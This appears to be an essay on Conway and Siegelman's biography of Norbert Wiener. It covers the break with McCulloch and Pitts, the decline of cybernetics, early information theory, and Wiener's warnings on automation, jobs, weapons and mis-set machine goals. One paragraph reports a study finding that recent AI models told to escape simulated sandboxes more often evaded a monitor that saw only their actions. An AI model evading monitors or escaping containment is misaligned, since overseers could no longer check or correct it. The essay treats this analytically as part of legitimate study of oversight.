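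The daughters' memories make it more believable that Margaret would invent such a thing. They said she often accused them of sexual misconduct, and that when they came home with pierced ears she accused them of trying to seduce their father. They also said she admired Hitler and kept two copies of *Mein Kampf* in her bedroom. O'Neill remembered a hard-working immigrant and "good sport" who held a difficult household together, and denied that her aunt was scheming, crazy or "quasi-Nazi". But O'Neill was not at the dinner, and people can treat a visiting niece very differently from their own children. Her letter gives reason to doubt the portrait of Margaret as a villain, but does little to contradict Rosenblueth.

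Wiener also had older grievances against the group. Lettvin recalls taking the blame when Pitts lost a manuscript Wiener was working on. Vallée (2006), a French cybernetician who had known Wiener and reviewed the book for the journal Kybernetes, reports that Pitts's carelessness kept Wiener from getting credit for being ahead of Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. Because Wiener already felt let down, he might have needed little further provocation to break with the group.

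Rosenblueth's story is probably true in outline. He was close to Wiener and had no obvious reason to make it up, and it explains an otherwise baffling break. Dyson found the evidence convincing but said it would not convict a murderer in court. Brown called the argument "compelling", while Glanville had heard dissent from people who knew Wiener. Later writers have tended to leave out the doubts. The science writer Amanda Gefter retold the story in an article on Pitts, relying on Conway and Siegelman, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic*, repeated her version as fact. Neither added a new witness, so their retellings do not strengthen the original evidence.

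### Did the break, or Wiener's politics, end cybernetics?

As Brown summarises it, Conway and Siegelman argue that the break was the "death knell" for cybernetics as a unified field. It ended the group's collaboration with Wiener and was a disaster for Pitts, who lost interest in almost everything, burned all that he had written and died after years of despair. McCulloch also suffered badly. But the group kept studying the brain as a system that handles messages. By Lettvin's account, it had produced its first major study, which mapped electrical activity in the spinal cord, by 1955. By 1957 it had finished the experiments for its best-known paper, on what a frog's eye signals to its brain, and McCulloch and Pitts were still suggesting questions for it to answer.

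The timing also fits the argument poorly. Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), as summarised in the review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, describes a "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. If the break had been the main cause, one would expect the decline to start sooner. Conway and Siegelman could reply that a subject can be fashionable while its core is falling apart. Losing the link between Wiener and the brain researchers may well have made cybernetics harder to hold together, but that is a weaker claim than saying the break killed it.

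They also point to Wiener's politics. In late 1946 he refused to give Boeing a copy of his wartime report on prediction, and in January 1947 he announced in the Atlantic Monthly that he would publish nothing that "irresponsible militarists" could use. Glanville took Conway and Siegelman to mean that by turning away both government and business, Wiener had made his subject impossible to support. His refusal did considerable harm to his own projects, but other people in the field could still take the money. Lettvin set up his first laboratory with $5,000 that von Neumann had helped to obtain from the Office of Naval Research.

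The government files are also relevant here. Wiener wrote to and visited scientists all over the world whatever their politics, which made him a suspect, and Davis learned from the book that his spirits were very low in 1950. Vallée, who met Wiener in those years, heard that officials considered him "pink" rather than "red". By the end of 1954, after the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, he was more or less free of suspicion. The publisher's jacket text makes the stronger claim that the FBI and CIA pursued him to thwart his activism and the growing influence of cybernetics. Evidence that officials watched Wiener does not show that they held back his science. He kept his post and continued to publish and travel. He told audiences in the Soviet Union, where cybernetics had official backing, that science must be free of political ideology. The American government eventually gave him the National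 Medal of Science, which Brink (2023) lists among his honours in *Norbert Wiener*.

Glanville considered the book's account of the decline of cybernetics "too simple and too unitary" and offered two other explanations. One was neglect by its own practitioners, whom he compared to builders who leave a box of tools on a site and are surprised to find it empty at the end of the day. The other, which he credited to the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby, was the loss of military funding. Under the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, the Defense Department could pay only for research with a direct link to a military function, and much of cybernetics had depended on funding with looser conditions. The amendment came too late to have started a decline in the 1960s, but it could have prevented a recovery.

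Dyson had a technical explanation for the decline of cybernetics. Wiener wrote about it mostly in terms of analogue signals, which vary continuously, like the voltage in a gun's control circuit. Shannon's theory of digital messages was easier to apply, and digital computers were soon replacing analogue ones. Engineers learned Shannon's theory as part of their basic training and forgot about cybernetics. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of Kline's history, adds that cybernetics suffered from being a research field, a worldview, a fad and a theory of automation all at once. Both explanations seem stronger than the break with McCulloch, because they would apply to researchers who had never met Wiener.

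Some people deny that cybernetics ended. Glanville believed that it survived as second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system being studied. If he was right, Conway and Siegelman were explaining the decline of a name and of one group of people more than the end of a set of ideas.

### Was there a science of communication before Wiener?

In *Reintroducing Wiener*, a Technology and Society article abridged from a 2014 keynote, Conway and Siegelman write that "there simply was no rigorous science of communication before Wiener". They cite a 1930 paper in which he described electronic signals as "data", and his classified 1942 wartime report. They acknowledge that other engineers introduced new terms and formulas in those years, but do not think this affects the claim.

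Judging the book requires some mathematics. Suppose a sender picks one of eight equally likely messages. The receiver could identify it by asking three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities. The message therefore conveys log₂(8) = 3 bits of information. With 16 equally likely messages, it would convey 4 bits.

Two engineers in the Bell telephone system had the core of this idea before 1930. In 1924 Harry Nyquist showed that the speed at which a telegraph line can carry messages depends on the logarithm of the number of different current levels in use. In 1928 Ralph Hartley defined the information in a message of n symbols, each chosen from s possibilities, as

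H = n log s

With a base-2 logarithm, this gives 3 bits for a single choice among eight. This general, quantitative measure of information appeared two years before the Wiener paper that Conway and Siegelman cite. ArtsJournal's *How The Information Age Became The Information Age* says that two Bell engineers were the first to consider how to put information on a scientific footing, and that Shannon's paper singled them out.

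But Hartley's formula ignores how likely each message is. Suppose that one of the eight messages turns up half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally, so that each has a probability of 1/14. Hartley's measure still gives 3 bits. A measure that takes account of probability gives an average of

½ log₂(2) + ½ log₂(14) ≈ 2.4 bits

The average is lower because the receiver can often guess what is coming. Wiener's real contribution was to treat communication statistically in this way. In the 1942 report, he related the information in a message to the probability of that message among all those that could have been sent. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch also credited him with proposing to measure information by the logarithm of the reciprocal of a probability.

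Shannon published the full theory in a 1948 paper. In *The Essential Message*, a history of that paper, Guizzo (2003) describes how Shannon made the bit the basic unit and showed how to compress data before sending it. Shannon also proved that a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as one likes if the rate stays below a definite limit. Neither Hartley nor Wiener had anything comparable. Shannon said the theory owed much of its basic philosophy to Wiener, and Wiener acknowledged that Shannon's early work on logic and switching came before his own interest in that area.

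So the claim is too strong. It gives too little credit to Nyquist and Hartley, who came before Wiener, and to Shannon for what he did after him. Conway and Siegelman could defensibly say that Wiener was among the first to build communication theory on probability, and that wartime secrecy hid how early he had done it. But the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently worked out much of the same theory of prediction at about the same time.

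The jacket text also overstates Wiener's war work, giving it a "pivotal role" in the Allied victory. Conway and Siegelman acknowledge in the 2014 article that his gun-control device never saw combat. Dyson adds that neither Wiener's system nor the Bell system the army chose could reliably shoot down aircraft until shells had fuses that set them off near the target.

### What reviewers made of the book

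Mathematicians were the most likely to find something missing from *Dark Hero*. Krantz noted that it covers Wiener's inner life at far greater length than his enormous contributions to mathematics. Dyson called Conway and Siegelman "ignorant of mathematics" and therefore unable to show in detail what Wiener did, though he thought they explained well what cybernetics was and what Wiener wanted from it. Davis referred readers who wanted theorems to Masani, but highly recommended *Dark Hero* for its portrait of Wiener as a human being. Vallée disagreed with Krantz and Dyson and found the science accurate and clear. Both sides could be right, since a writer can describe a theory correctly in words and still leave out the reasoning that made it an achievement.

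Brown valued what the book revealed about the family and the fate of cybernetics at MIT, but complained that Margaret more or less vanishes from the story after the break. Conway and Siegelman turn to Wiener's travels in India and the Soviet Union and leave unclear how much his marriage still mattered. If she had as much power over his career as they argue, the reader would want to know how she used it in his last dozen years.

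In MIT Technology Review, Mark Williams called Conway and Siegelman "unable to think deeply or write well" and quoted a clumsy sentence about a hero who had "fallen through the cracks in the information age". Publishers Weekly quoted much of the same sentence with approval, in a review that called *Dark Hero of the Information Age* compelling and readable. Some newspaper reviewers also liked the prose. Williams's criticism of their thinking is more serious and partly fair. Conway and Siegelman were good at finding people and documents, but they tended to draw larger conclusions than the evidence allowed.

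The New York Times reviewed the book twice. An extract from the science section's review, reproduced in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"*, is mostly about Wiener, who, according to the reviewer, often missed out on credit because he was "chronically ahead of his time". The society has an obvious interest in Wiener's reputation, and nearly everything it reproduces is favourable. Clive Thompson wrote the other review, in March 2005. A reader whose letter appears in the same collection thought Thompson was kind to Conway and Siegelman but objected to his describing Wiener as a "backroom influencer" and as "smaller than history". Thompson evidently liked the biography but did not accept its estimate of Wiener.

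Twenty years on, readers interested in the mathematics still have reason to start with other books. In his online reading guide *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)*, updated in November 2025, the statistician Cosma Shalizi recommends Heims and Masani and lists *Dark Hero* among the books he has yet to read.

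## What have Conway and Siegelman warned about intelligent machines, and how do the warnings stand in 2026?

Conway and Siegelman have said fairly little of their own about intelligent machines. In their American Society for Cybernetics notice, they describe *Dark Hero* as giving "new voice to Wiener's warnings". They added some warnings about present-day technology in a 2014 keynote, but even there they mostly interpreted Wiener. Their claims are easier to judge after reading Wiener, who was more specific and sometimes meant something different.

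### Wiener on weapons and work

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) explained why he refused to give Boeing his wartime report. The company wanted it for work on guided missiles, which he thought could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans. He also thought the atomic bomb had shown that scientists who work on weapons end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust with it. He knew his refusal was largely symbolic, because the company could get the report from the government, but he wanted to raise the issue and let other scientists make up their own minds.

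By 1949 Wiener had decided that refusing was not enough. A large corporation had asked him whether it should go into automatic controls, and he knew he would recommend a small, cheap, fast computer that took readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, turned the shafts that ran the machinery, and checked their position to correct itself. He was sure this would lead to "the factory without employees". He turned the corporation down and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or perhaps within two years if a war forced factories to replace conscripted workers.

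Wiener told Reuther that the union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for workers, or suppress the idea completely, and that he would back either policy. His offer to help with suppression is surprising because a year earlier he had written in *Cybernetics* that scientists did not "even have the choice of suppressing" these developments, in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. He may have thought a union could suppress them even though scientists could not.

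Wiener's best-known forecast came in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (reprinted on the blog Rough Type). He expected demand for repetitive factory work to end abruptly, but thought farm labourers were safer for a while because they had to cope with varied ground, crops and weather. He expected the effects to be worse than those of earlier mechanisation, because the new machines would replace people's judgement as well as their muscles.

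### How a machine can do the wrong thing well

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its games. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to those that fit best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers. The programmers had chosen the factors, but they could no longer follow many of the steps that led to a move.

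This matters more when the machine's actions have consequences. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Suppose that it makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000. The control system measures output and corrects any shortfall, much as the motor of an anti-aircraft gun corrects its aim. The feedback works perfectly but has the wrong target, because nobody has connected the sales figures to the controls. Every day 4,000 unsold bottles pile up, and after six months there are more than 700,000. In Wiener's version the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

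The owner could have saved himself by looking in the warehouse. Wiener was more worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to check on them. He compared their operators to people with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. An off switch is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. He concluded that people must make certain beforehand that the goal they give such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

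He applied this to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Researchers now call the general problem of giving AI systems the right goals "alignment". The LessWrong forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how much of the later discussion of AI risk is already in Wiener's article.

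*God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) repeats the argument and adds practical advice. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against known dangers, such as a pump that might burst, but of very little value against dangers nobody had recognised. For machine translation, he suggested that the machine offer several versions of a sentence and that an expert choose among them and teach it, as a schoolteacher would. He wanted doctors to keep the same role in diagnosis. So he wanted people to oversee machines by judging their work while there was still time to change it.

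### The 2014 keynote

Conway and Siegelman gave a keynote in Boston in June 2014, at a conference on Wiener run by the engineers' association IEEE. They thought that Wiener, seeing the twenty-first century, would have been delighted by modern artificial limbs but would have despaired at how accurate his gloomier predictions had been. Technology and Society published an abridged version of the talk in its 2015 volume.

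They told the audience that robots now had "exactly those kinds of autonomous learning and self-programming capacities Wiener worried about most". They gave no examples, and the claim was too strong for 2014, when most factory robots still repeated fixed movements. Learning was not new, since the checkers programs had done it by 1960, but self-programming is a bigger step. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener thought computers were very nearly incapable of programming themselves when people's ideas were still vague. By 2026 people routinely describe a program in ordinary words and have an AI model write it, so the claim is now much more accurate, though it fits software better than robots.

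### "Perfect programming and tireless human oversight"

In the keynote, as Technology and Society printed it, Conway and Siegelman call the golem, the clay figure that a rabbi of Prague was said to have brought to life, a timely metaphor for intelligent technology. They continue that, according to Wiener, the technology will prove "a two-edged sword" and sooner or later wound its users badly unless it has "perfect programming and tireless human oversight". They cite pages 53 to 56 of *God & Golem, Inc.*

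The two-edged sword on page 56 is sorcery, not programming. By sorcery Wiener means "the use of great powers for base purposes". His sorcerers are "gadget worshipers", people who like machines because machines obey without argument. Some of them also want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. Wiener objects to the motives of the people in charge, and a perfectly programmed machine would serve those motives well.

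A passage a few pages later supports the paraphrase better. Wiener writes that the designers of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process, which comes close to asking for perfect programming. But he stresses this because people normally look ahead only so far and deal with new difficulties as they arise. He thinks designers are likely to fall short of perfect foresight, which is why he wanted the handle in the car. Conway and Siegelman have combined two warnings from neighbouring pages and lost the one about motives. This is odd, because that warning would have supported their own conclusion that the remedy is moral responsibility.

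Oversight has also become harder in a way that being "tireless" does not address. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. More diligence will not fix this if overseers lack the information they need, which was the point of Wiener's comparison with ataxia.

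### Jobs

Conway and Siegelman admitted that many people still thought Wiener's forecast of unemployment overblown, but said the trend was "turning in his direction". They relied on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had reported that advances in computing, robotics and automation software were destroying jobs faster than they created them. The Society Pages had also noted how closely Brynjolfsson and McAfee's predictions resembled Wiener's, and repeated their example of Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer that planned to buy a million robots in three years. Such a plan is weak evidence about employment, though, because a growing company may add both robots and workers.

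Wiener's own forecast had already failed on the timetable he gave Reuther. His ten to twenty years ended in 1969, when American unemployment was about 3.5 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in the worst year of the Depression. The Korean War, which began ten months after the letter, did not bring the quicker crisis either. According to an article quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the first wave of automation, from the 1960s, put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But as Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?*, mass unemployment did not follow.

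*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay written for a research institute concerned with AI risk, blames Wiener's neglect of economics. It borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make 10 hot dogs in buns. If a machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same people can share out the work again and make 15 hot dogs in buns, with everyone still employed.

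The example assumes that displaced workers can find other paid work. Readers who replied to the essay argued that Wiener doubted exactly this. He was thinking of machines that could do the routine work of the human brain, and those had not yet arrived. One reader compared workers to horses, which were once productive and are now mostly pets. This is a good defence of Wiener's logic, but his dates were still wrong. It also makes the forecast hard to test, because its defenders can always say that the relevant machines are still to come.

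The evidence Conway and Siegelman cited in 2014 has not held up well. American employers added about 13 million jobs between mid-2014 and the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while unemployment fell from about 6 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. Conway and Siegelman also said that manufacturing jobs were vanishing faster, as a share of the economy, than during the Great Depression. Manufacturing had lost about a third of its jobs in the ten years to 2010, but it had been slowly adding them for four years when they spoke. Imports and the recession of 2008–09 also explain much of the earlier fall, so it does not reliably measure the effect of robots.

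Generative AI is a more relevant test of Wiener's idea because it can do some work that needs judgement. Afifi-Sabet makes this distinction in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* and notes that AI has affected the number of entry-level jobs, although overall unemployment has not risen much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their conclusion that there has been no widespread displacement is quite different from what Conway and Siegelman took from Brynjolfsson in 2014.

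Findings from other countries are mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

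The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because a fall in hiring across the board must have some cause other than AI. The French comparison partly addresses this, since a general slowdown would not by itself hit exposed occupations harder. But those occupations may differ in other ways, for example if they hired unusually heavily just before. Most likely, AI has made some employers slower to hire beginners, and few have so far used it to cut existing staff. That could still be serious for young people, who need a first job to gain experience. But it is nowhere near as bad as the 1930s, and it is happening largely in office work rather than in the factories that Wiener, Conway and Siegelman had in mind.

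### Weapons and the Genoa meeting

Conway and Siegelman thought Wiener would be at odds with every military over its growing reliance on "intelligent cyberwarfare weapons systems that have a penchant for tragic errors". They named no weapon or incident. "Cyberwarfare" usually means attacks on computers and networks, and it is not clear whether they meant those or armed drones and missiles. A specific incident would have helped, because a tragic error can come from the software, bad intelligence or a careless operator, and each calls for a different remedy.

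They had probably heard a more detailed discussion eight years earlier. According to their notice, in 2006 they took part in an international conference on robotics and ethics in Genoa, sponsored by the European Union. This was almost certainly the Roboethics Atelier, which ran from 27 February to 3 March with funding from the European Robotics Research Network (EURON). The organisers' announcement, Scuola di Robotica's *About Roboethics* (2006), describes a workshop for robotics scientists and people from the humanities. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) reports that the organisers asked each participant to prepare a major contribution in their own field. Conway and Siegelman therefore presumably prepared something, but what they said is unknown.

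The meeting led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), which lists *Dark Hero* among its general references, along with two of Wiener's books and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. The organisers evidently knew the book, though the listing does not show that it influenced them. They concentrated on the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and set aside whether robots could be moral themselves. Conway and Siegelman later took the same approach.

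The roadmap is much more specific about weapons than the keynote. It lists problems with military robots, including that they cope badly with the complexity of a hostile setting, that machine learning makes their behaviour unpredictable, and that it is hard to decide who is liable for their crimes. It also lists benefits, including fewer dead soldiers and unemotional behaviour that might be more ethical than a human's. Conway and Siegelman did not discuss benefits, so they offered no way to weigh the errors they complained of against those of human soldiers.

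On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision shows that many governments consider such weapons a real problem, but it does not yet restrict any of them. It followed 13 years of talks, which had begun before the keynote, though Conway and Siegelman did not mention them.

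### Whose responsibility?

Conway and Siegelman concluded that, for Wiener, "the only solution" was for scientists and engineers to take more moral and social responsibility. Wiener did ask for this, but he did not act as if it were the only solution. He wrote to Reuther because he had seen the limits of that approach. In the letter he said that if he merely stood aside, other people, probably less friendly to labour, would give the industrialists the same ideas. He wanted Reuther's union to adopt a policy because a large organisation, unlike a professor, could bargain over how factories used the machines.

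An engineer who objects to a weapon or an AI system today faces the same difficulty. Refusing may be right, and it may persuade colleagues, but the employer can usually find someone else. Responsible engineers are more useful when a law or an agreement between competitors prevents less responsible ones from taking over the work. The keynote covers neither such rules nor Wiener's 1960 argument about the purposes people give to machines, although that argument is probably the part of his work most relevant to AI today.

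Conway and Siegelman do not seem to have returned to the subject in any prominent way since large language models became important. Their 2014 talk came too early to be expected to deal with such models. IEEE held another workshop on Wiener in 2023, about automation and work. The resulting article, by Lajoie, Mareels and colleagues in *The Future of Work in the Age of Automation*, lists 20 authors, and neither Conway nor Siegelman is among them. No statement by either of them on language models, alignment or the regulation of AI has been found, though they may have made one in a hard-to-find talk or interview.
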